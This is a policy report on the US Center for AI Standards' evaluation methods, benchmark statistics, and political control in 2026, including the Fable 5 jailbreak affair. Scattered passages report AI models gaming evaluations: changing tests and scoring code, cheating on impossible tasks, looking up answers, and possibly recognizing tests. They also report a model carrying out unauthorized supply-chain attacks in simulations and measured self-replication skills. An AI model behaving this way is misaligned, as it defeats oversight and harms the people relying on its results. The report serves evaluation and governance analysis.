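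Most of this is ordinary good practice, but having it in writing is still useful. For example, Lutnick's sweeping warning about foreign AI would not have met the guidance for the third stage.

Princeton University researchers wanted the draft to go further. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls the draft's structure "well-designed" but objects that benchmarks mostly measure how often a model succeeds and neglect how reliable it is. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. The same agent often got different results on the same task, and a harmless change in wording could make it fail. Accuracy rose steadily in models released from early 2024 to late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

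NIST had presented the number of benchmark runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose two agents both succeed 70% of the time. If one always fails on the same 30% of tasks, a company can keep those tasks for its staff. If the other can fail on any task, somebody has to check everything it does.

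A second letter, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), came from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups, mostly civil rights and consumer organizations. The alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether several models steered home buyers by race, and concluded that the most important decisions came in the first stage, because a well-run test can still miss the harm that matters. The groups ask NIST to explicitly require tests for discrimination in fields such as housing, lending and employment, and to help create benchmarks for them.

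NIST cannot require this through voluntary guidance, but the groups were right about the first stage. No statistical method can determine whether hacking or housing discrimination matters more. In an older draft on its AI measurement work, NIST acknowledged that it could not address every use of AI and planned to concentrate on those "where the need for measurement is greatest", but someone still has to decide which uses those are.

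### What a score of 70% means

AI 800-3, which the Center wrote with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, covers the statistics. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on all the similar questions the evaluator could have asked. Evaluators usually care about the second but often report a score without saying which they mean.

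Suppose a model answers 200 questions once each and gets 70% right. The usual standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 63.6% to 76.4%. This interval is sound for generalized accuracy.

The variance of a single answer, scored as one or zero, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It has two sources. Some questions are harder for the model than others, and the model may also get the same question right one time and wrong the next, because it chooses its words partly at random. If *pᵢ* is the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly, then:

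0.21 = (variance of *pᵢ* between questions) + (average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) within questions)

Suppose the first part is 0.12 and the second is 0.09. To estimate this split, the evaluator has to ask at least some questions more than once. If the model answers every question *k* times, the standard error becomes:

√((0.12 + 0.09/*k*)/200)

With ten runs, the within-question part of the variance shrinks from 0.09 to 0.009, and the interval narrows from plus or minus 6.4 points to about 5.0. Even unlimited runs would only narrow it to 4.8, because the test would still have the same 200 questions. Benchmark accuracy concerns only those questions, so its interval doesn't include the between-question part.

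| Test | Answers to score | 95% interval for similar questions | 95% interval for these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one run | 200 | ±6.4 | ±4.2 |
| 200 questions, ten runs | 2,000 | ±5.0 | ±1.3 |
| 400 questions, one run | 400 | ±4.5 | ±2.9 |

Doubling the number of questions improves an estimate of generalized accuracy more than running each question ten times, and it takes a fifth as many answers. But good new questions are expensive, particularly in subjects such as virology, so evaluators often rerun the questions they have instead.

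#### A rival that scores 75%

Suppose a rival model scores 75% after one run. If the two models had answered separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.21/200 + 0.1875/200), or about 4.5 points. The rival's lead would be 5 points, give or take 8.7, so the rival could be anywhere from about 4 points worse to 14 points better.

If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can learn more by comparing them question by question. The questions that both got right, or both got wrong, say nothing about which is better. Two possible results show how much the remaining questions matter:

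| | Both right | Only the first model right | Only the rival right | Both wrong | Rival's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models often disagree | 120 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 5 points, −1.9 to 11.9 |
| Models rarely disagree | 136 | 4 | 14 | 46 | 5 points, 0.9 to 9.1 |

The scores are 70% and 75% in both rows, but only the second row gives good evidence that the rival is better. The standard error is √((*d* − 0.05²)/200), where *d* is the share of questions on which only one model was right. Readers can't calculate the standard error from the two percentages alone, but they can from question-by-question results, which is a good reason for evaluators to share them.

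A real lead on one benchmark may also not hold beyond it. With ten runs per question and similar variation for both models, a 5-point gap would be clear on the 200 questions but might disappear on a new set. NIST found pairs of real models whose benchmark accuracy might differ significantly while their generalized accuracy did not.

#### A statistical model of all the questions

NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have used for years. They resemble the item response method behind the Center's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4. When NIST tried them on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, they often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. However, they require more assumptions, which evaluators should disclose and check.

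The method can also expose odd features of a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the models did especially poorly on chemistry. The question writers' judgments of difficulty had little to do with how well the models performed. Models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning tasks, one on reading simple tables and the other on formal logic, but these averages hid differences in consistency. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but their results varied more from one table question to another.

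The same reasoning weakens some of the Center's own comparisons. Its version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks in the logs it searched for cheating. If it used the same 15 in December 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking's lead of almost 14 points over DeepSeek V3.1 amounts to about two tasks. If the variance between tasks was also 0.12, each score's interval would extend more than 17 points either way, however many times the Center ran the test. So the Center may have had better reason than the raw scores suggest to call Kimi "only a modest improvement."

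### Measuring uplift

NIST's November 2026 draft, SP 2400-801, covers uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance. Until then, governments had left much of this subject to others. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes uplift studies and refers readers to the RAND Corporation for advice on designing them. The Network consists of government bodies, including the Center, from nine countries and the European Union.

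An uplift study compares people who use a model with people who have only the usual tools, such as internet search. Suppose 200 novices try a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one, and researchers randomly give half of them the model as well as the internet. If 30 people succeed with the model and 20 without it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), about 6.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 22 points, and the model could have helped a great deal or not at all.

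The researchers would need about 570 people in each group to narrow the interval to 5 points either way. Participants also need time to learn how to use the model, and researchers may learn little about a real weapon from a task safe enough to assign to novices. A good written method can prevent a badly designed comparison, but it can't make such studies quick or cheap. Developers may have replaced the model by the time a large study ends.

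### Problems that written methods cannot settle

#### Unequal elicitation

According to the Network's guide, fair elicitation can mean giving every model the same prompt and settings, or adapting them to get the best work out of each. But a shared prompt may suit one model badly, and an evaluator who adapts the prompts may try harder with a familiar model. The guide calls for evaluators to record what they tried and why, which lets others see some of the imbalance but doesn't remove it.

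Careful elicitation also uses up questions. If evaluators adjust their prompts on the same questions used for the final score, they will overestimate the model's ability. As a starting point, the Network's guide suggests setting aside two to five questions for exploration, using 70% to 80% of the set for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. With a set of 200, even 30% leaves only 60 questions. A score of 70% would then have an interval of about 11.6 points either way, nearly twice as wide as with all 200. The guide notes that a larger set would need a smaller share for tuning, but for many dangerous abilities no large set exists.

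#### Leaked questions

A model may have seen the questions in training or find them online during the test. NIST's *Background* cites tests in which the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up answers. When Scale blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many AI models and benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. A written rule can call for blocking such sites and keeping questions private, but someone then has to write the private questions, guard them and replace any that leak.

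NIST took on part of this job itself with its AI Technology Evaluation program. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the program will begin with models that handle both images and text, so it does not yet help much with hacking or biology. Like the face recognition tests, the program relies on secret data that NIST can't simply hand out to every laboratory. Limiting NIST to writing methods would rule out this fairly effective solution, unless NIST gave the data to another body. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

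#### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. The Network's guide tells evaluators to report when a model mentions the test, but warns that a model may notice the test without mentioning it. Adding questions or runs won't help, because the same bias can affect every answer. Measuring awareness that a model doesn't express is still an open research problem, so NIST has no method it could require evaluators or developers to use.

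#### Methods that go out of date

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The Network still cited that draft in July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. In the meantime, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 all came out. Benchmarks also become too easy. GPT-5 scored 87% on the Center's GPQA test in 2025, which left little room to distinguish it from a better model. Even a carefully built test can stop working when a company withdraws the AI model that scores the answers, a risk NFHA encountered in its housing work.

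The Network's July guide does not cover building new tests or interpreting results. It also leaves out safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for much of the advice on agents. These subjects are among the most important for national security. Governments could agree more easily on question-and-answer tests because evaluators understand them better.

Some guidance can be published faster. The Center released its posts on cheating without a formal comment period, and described changes it was already making to its own tests. In autumn 2026, according to its publications list, NIST also issued practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. Short notes like these are probably more useful for frontier models than a long standard that takes years to finish. But evaluators who need a fixed standard, such as accredited laboratories, cannot change their procedures each time a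 new post appears.

### Whether NIST has to run tests to write good methods

People who want NIST to keep testing can argue that nobody writes a good method without practice. An inexperienced author might ban internet access without realizing that a hacking test may need to download software. An author who has never read a failed transcript may not know that a formatting error can look like a lack of skill. Frontier models also find new ways to fail or cheat, so experience with older models may not be enough.

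The cheating work is strong evidence for this. The Center found its leaked answer and unclear instructions by examining its own logs, and based its advice on those mistakes. When NIST announced AI 800-2, it also credited the Center's work with leading American companies on evaluating frontier models, along with wider research. Other governments took up some of the results. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits many of the Center's efforts, including the draft, with shaping the preliminary agreement the Network reached after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. That is the Center's own account, but the July guide supports it by repeatedly referring evaluators to AI 800-2.

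But others often learned the same lessons first. NIST says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in January 2025 that models were changing tests and scoring code to get higher scores. Users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents could find future versions of the code in its records. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests and found that some leading models cheated on most of them. NIST could have learned a lot by reading this work and asking for the transcripts.

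The statistical report, AI 800-3, is weaker evidence for the argument. NIST needed results from many models, but it used common benchmarks, and the method doesn't require secret access to unreleased models. The Princeton researchers got useful evidence on reliability in a similar way, and a university could have written much of the report.

Testing experience can also narrow an agency's view. The Center's assignment concentrates on hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and it could run many more hacking tests without learning what a fair housing test needs. NFHA, which had tested housing recommendations, found that the draft gave too little help with housing discrimination.

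NIST can gain some of the missing experience by working with outside testers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale partnered with the Center to publish DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Under this arrangement, a private company builds the test, and NIST staff work closely enough with the company to learn what goes wrong.

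The learning argument therefore justifies keeping a testing team at NIST, but not one that tests every frontier model before release. A team could learn how methods fail from a sample of difficult models, its own experiments and other evaluators' transcripts. It would need some access to the newest models, since old ones may not cheat in the latest ways, but that is a much smaller job than routinely testing the whole industry's models.

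### Whether NIST can judge its own method

The opposing argument is that an organization that runs tests will not judge its own methods impartially. A rule that made the Center's past results look weak would embarrass it, so it might prefer rules that match its existing software or describe its own shortcuts as acceptable practice. Others would then copy the same mistakes on NIST's authority. When NIST had private laboratories test encryption products, the testers were at least separate from the people writing the standard, although that did not prevent the failure of Dual_EC_DRBG.

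The Center has both roles, which can cause trouble even when everyone acts in good faith. Staff who have used a harness for a year may stop noticing its faults. The Center did not realize that it was running SWE-bench Verified differently from others until it read their transcripts.

The evidence from the Center's publications is mixed. The Center disclosed embarrassing mistakes, including the leaked answer, and changed its procedures. It also reported cheating by models from companies whose cooperation it depended on. An agency determined to protect its reputation would probably have said less. But the Center decided which logs to search and which examples to publish, and it keeps its version of CVE-Bench private, so outsiders can't repeat the search on the benchmark where cheating was most common.

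NIST could have made the comment process more open. It invited anyone to criticize AI 800-2 but did not plan to publish the responses, though it warned that they might still be subject to public disclosure. The Princeton and NFHA letters are public because their authors posted them. For AI 200-2, another draft on testing AI, open for comment from August to October 2026, NIST said it might release comments. Publishing all the comments on AI 800-2, with NIST's answers, would let readers see whether NIST rejected criticism that applied to the Center's own tests.

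The Network offers some outside review, but the Center founded it and helped shape its first agreement, and NIST says the Center will use it to advocate for American interests. Approval from the other members is useful evidence that experts can accept the methods but weaker evidence that the methods are impartial, especially because the British institute also runs joint tests with the Center.

As a partial remedy, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which worked on AI 800-3 with the Center, could review the Center's methods before publication, and outside evaluators could rerun a sample of the Center's tests. The reviewers would need access to the private tasks and full transcripts, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. They would also need permission to publish their disagreements, because a favorable review would not be reassuring if the Center could have suppressed an unfavorable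 one.

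## Testing before release and control from the White House, 2026

Outside reviewers can add little to the Center's credibility if politicians decide who runs it and what it may publish. In 2026 the White House removed one of the Center's directors and reportedly ordered a halt to its public assessments. During the same months, more American companies gave the Center early access to their models.

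### A director for four days

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose", and the administration labeled the company a supply chain risk. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first shared it only with selected organizations.

That month Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the Center's director. The White House removed him after four days. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, links the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. There was a reasonable objection to Burns, since he would have been testing a recent employer's models. But removing a director because the president's staff dislike that employer also raises doubts about the Center's neutrality.

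Chris Fall replaced him. At about the same time, according to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the Center: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters relayed the official's account in October from the news site The Information. The White House was therefore helping to run the Center months before the press reported it.

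### The agreements of May 5

On May 5 the Center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, so it now had agreements with five leading American developers.

Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the Center can evaluate models before public release and again afterwards. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which few private testers could offer.

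By then the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that companies had not yet released. The public has seen results from only a handful. In the announcement, NIST gave no rule for when the Center would publish results or whether a company could object. Later in May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

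The companies' willingness to sign is further evidence against the old fear that testing would drive them away from NIST. OpenAI also called for a stronger Center in early June. But all five developers wanted government business and had just watched the administration punish Anthropic in a contract dispute, so their consent is weaker evidence of trust than it was in 2024.

The Center had about $15 million for 2026. According to Transformer, $10 million came from Congress and the rest was half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. A two-year loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. In November, the Associated Press put the Center's budget at $10 million a year, apparently without the loan. Britain's institute has almost six times as much money as the Center, by Transformer's count.

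### What a president can require

The day before the Center announced the agreements, news outlets reported that the White House was considering a review system for new models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the president could invite companies to take part but probably could not force them to.

They considered three laws. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because using either against American AI companies would stretch it further than courts were likely to accept. The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting rule, took more work:

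- Title I lets the president make companies put defense contracts first. A review of a commercial model is not a contract for anything.
- Title III offers loans and grants for producing critical goods, which gives no power to inspect them.
- Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, including their books and records. Ball and Frazier read this as a way to find weak points in defense supply chains, and doubted that it could make a company hand over a model.

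They called this a preliminary review because the administration had not published its own legal theory. The Title VII point is the most open to dispute, because "information" is a broad word and Biden's lawyers had relied on it.

Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary period of two or three weeks in which the Center would test a model before its general release. If the Center found that the model endangered hospitals or local governments, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's director could then draw on an emergency fund to help those hospitals or governments prepare, but only after determining that a "specific significant incident" was likely to happen imminently. A new model that might help many unknown attackers may not meet that standard. Still, the plan gave the Center the clear job of measuring the model and passing the result to an agency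 that could act on it.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed an order on June 2 that gave the lead role to other agencies. He had planned to sign it at a ceremony with technology executives but canceled the event hours beforehand. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, writes that phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders reportedly led to the cancellation.

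Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers frontier models and divides the work as follows. "Secretary of war" is the administration's title for the defense secretary.

| Task | Who is in charge | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers | Treasury secretary; secretary of war, through the NSA's director; homeland security secretary, through CISA's director | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; commerce secretary, through NIST's director |
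| Determine what counts as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA's director, others from the Department of War as appropriate |

NIST's director advises on the first task and has no named role in the second. The order does not mention the Center. Even the advisory role was added late, since the May draft left Commerce out of the consultation chain, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

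Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose, so the public may wait longer than a month. The benchmarks cover only hacking, so the scheme leaves out the Center's work on biology and chemical weapons.

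Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This fits Ball and Frazier's view of the law. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and Trump preserved agencies' existing powers elsewhere in the order.

#### The case for and against the NSA

The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and much of what it knows about foreign attackers is secret. A private company, or even the Center, could easily miss a danger that the NSA would recognize.

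But the order lets the government keep the threshold secret as well as the test questions. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public will get no chance to comment on the criteria. It also expected foreign developers to hesitate to send models to an American intelligence agency. Outside researchers found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA method, because NIST had published the standard. They cannot check a classified benchmark for mistakes.

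Tillipman accepts secret test questions but objects to hiding the standard itself, because federal buyers may start to rely on it. An agency could require a supplier's model to have gone through the government's process, or just give a better rating to suppliers whose models have. Either would put pressure on companies even without a licensing law. FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, began as guidance and became, in practice, a condition of selling to agencies before Congress put it into law. In March the Center had already agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out AI models.

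She would have the Center publish a common methodology, accredit outside assessors and let them test under secure conditions. The NSA would supply secret details about threats in a confidential annex. Her proposal is close to NIST's system for encryption products. It would make the standard easier to challenge, although cleared assessors with enough skill might be hard to find.

### The June export controls

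On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners. By Friday night, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday evening after its researchers had got around some of Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. White House officials asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency said someone could strip away the model's guardrails, WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). At about 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, a source at the company told Axios. That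 evening, Anthropic received a letter barring access by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened in between. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness." A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

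#### What the Center had measured

The Center seems to have tested the model itself in the days before the shutdown, and Fall was briefed on its abilities, according to Transformer. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before release. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the release date and that nobody objected.

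None of this appears to have influenced the decision much. Transformer describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have mattered less, although his department imposed the controls. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, after the models had been offline for more than two days.

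The Center could have helped determine how much an attacker, once past the safeguards, would gain over using the models already available. This was the central technical question because people can get around most safeguards somehow. Anthropic made that comparison in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable had in Amazon's tests. In one case, Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

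Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's findings at the company's request, also thought the government had gone well beyond what they justified. In Sy and Hudgins' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* said many experts who had seen the findings held the same view. The Center, which has no model to sell, could probably have run a similar comparison in a few days.

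Officials may have to act on a serious warning before anyone has finished testing. A restriction of a day or two while the Center checked Amazon's findings would have been easier to defend than one that lasted 18 days.

The Center may have had more influence on the decision to lift the controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company says the Center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But Bessent and Wiles had also been pressing the department to reopen access, according to Transformer. The Center has not published its tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much they affected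 the decision.

#### A missing method

The affair also showed that companies and governments had no agreed method for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it.

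Writing such a scale is well within NIST's traditional work, though companies whose models would be judged by it were writing the first draft. A published scale might have made it harder for officials to treat a minor jailbreak as an emergency, but somebody would still have had to test Fable to score the jailbreak.

#### Whether the framework was still voluntary

Multiple sources told Fox Business the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the June 2 order. The classified benchmarks were not due until August 1, so the government was probably applying a threshold it had not finished writing. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

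OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that such steps amount to licensing without a law. That seems a fair description of the effect, at least for companies that had seen what happened to Anthropic.

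Ball and Frazier's legal argument still holds, but only narrowly. The export controls did not force Anthropic to submit a model for testing, and the powers Ball and Frazier had examined did not include export controls. But a company will find it hard to decline an invitation to testing when the government can take its product off the market within hours.

### The halt to published assessments

On June 9, the day Fable came out, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the Center to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the new order. Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Center could keep testing and sharing results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the Center was already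 doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked that the Center be allowed to publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published tests both helped researchers and alerted American businesses to unsafe Chinese models. He addressed his June 30 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, not to Lutnick or NIST, which suggests he thought the first two were in charge.

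The halt was either short or incomplete. The Center finished testing GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published the results nine days later in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its joint test of Kimi K3 with Britain followed later that month. The Center also issued guidance and helped publish a chemistry benchmark in the autumn, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the Center had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST's list of the Center's publications seems to include no assessment of a particular model after Kimi K3.

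The Center has published no full report on a new American model since 2024. It stopped long before the June instruction, so the instruction cannot be the reason it stopped. The companies' wish for confidentiality may be part of the reason.

### Closer to the White House

Fall resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's director also became acting head of the Center.

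In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. A few parts, such as the test questions, may need to stay secret, but there is no obvious security reason to hide which agency does what, how long a review takes or how a company can appeal. Officials also choose which "trusted partners" get early access, which is a valuable favor, and without published rules outsiders can't check whether they choose fairly. Reuters reports that the Center plays a role in the framework, though it is unclear how large.

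By October 12 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The nearest thing to an official explanation came from a White House official, who told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the Center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The same month, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

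On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press story in which two former government officials said the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two remained anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the Center, but gave a statement describing the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had requested from his science advisers.

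Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the Center could gain prominence and perhaps money. The Fable affair gives the second group a reasonable argument, because the Center had the relevant experts but was too far removed from the decision for them to influence it much.

But informal reporting is a bad way to give the Center influence. If an official asks for a change over the phone, there may be no record of who asked or why. The Center could brief the White House on urgent findings and still publish its reports through NIST without White House approval. That would give officials the advice they say they need while protecting the results from editing.

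### Testing and legal protection

People who want NIST only to set testing methods can cite these events. The reported halt applied to model assessments, while NIST kept issuing guidance for evaluators. Testing also drew the Center into national security decisions, which a president will always want to control. If NIST had never tested frontier models, the White House would have had less reason to choose the Center's director or supervise its staff.

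But giving up testing would not have protected NIST's methods from political control. In Executive Order 14409, Trump also moved an important piece of method writing from NIST to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. He gave them the work of designing a benchmark and setting a threshold, which is the kind of work that supporters of a narrower role want NIST to do.

Private testing did not keep politics out either. The most influential test result of the year came from Amazon, which sells its own AI models and owns part of Anthropic. The result reached the White House by telephone before outsiders could examine it.

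Moving the Center to another department would do little by itself to reduce White House control, because its new boss would still be a cabinet secretary who serves the president. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed placing it in the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's duty to promote business can conflict with safety. The Center might gain resources at the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and weapons experts.

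The events are therefore a better argument for legal protection than for ending NIST's testing. No law establishes the Center, so the administration can change its tasks, leaders and reporting lines whenever it likes. Members of Congress have drafted bills to make it permanent, but a statute alone would be weak protection, since NIST had one when a commerce secretary forced out its director over AD-X2.

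More specific rules would help. Congress could require the Center to publish each assessment, with secrets removed, by a fixed date and to record any changes that political officials request. It could also require the Commerce Department to get a technical assessment from the Center before restricting a model, or within a few days afterward in an emergency. Under these rules, the same officials would still have made the decision about Fable in June, but they would have had to explain in writing why Amazon's findings mattered if Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same code.

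## Where Britain, the EU and Asian countries placed model testing, 2023 to 2026

Other governments set up bodies to test AI models at about the same time as the United States, and most placed them outside their national measurement institutes.

| | Who tests models for the government | Where the tester sits | Who handles measurement | Can the tester demand access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Center | NIST | NIST | No |
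| Britain | AI Security Institute | Science department | National Physical Laboratory | No |
| EU | AI Office, or experts appointed to help it | European Commission | National institutes | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | National Metrology Institute of Japan | No |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | National Metrology Centre | No |

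France is a partial exception because its AI institute, created in early 2025, is a network of existing bodies that includes LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory.

### Britain's testers in a ministry

Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. The National Physical Laboratory keeps the country's measurement standards, and the British Standards Institution, a private body with a royal charter, publishes technical standards. The UK Accreditation Service checks that testing laboratories are competent.

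Testing and measurement are only partly separate, because the science department pays for both. In its spending plans, DSIT (2025) set aside £60 million for the institute in 2026/27 and £131 million for the National Measurement System, which funds the National Physical Laboratory and several others. One cabinet minister is therefore responsible for both budgets, much as the commerce secretary is for the Center and the rest of NIST.

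#### Money and staff

In July 2026 Transformer wrote that the institute had almost six times the Center's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratio is consistent with the institute's 2025/26 budget of £66 million. In October, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million. At that rate £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times the Center's $15 million. This year's planned £60 million is about 5.4 times as much.

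The gap may soon grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute but did not say over what period it would be spent. If it were spread over four years, it would raise the institute's budget by half.

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as people working on policy and operations. Many of them came from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Most offers for technical jobs are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, which is less than the leading developers pay. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* also describes rigid promotion rules that frustrate staff, and security clearances so slow and restrictive that experts who have not lived long in Britain may be unable to share what they know in classified settings. A bigger budget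 does not fix promotion rules or clearances, and the Center would face some of these problems under any American department.

#### What the institute has published

The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Adam Beaumont, then its director, wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer almost any harmful request.

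The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, combined two years of test results. The institute had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but some safeguards were improving. For some kinds of request, jailbreaking one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking the other. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

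The AI Security Institute also publishes unflattering results about current American models. On September 28, 2026, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Center has published no such report since 2024.

#### Credit in the system cards

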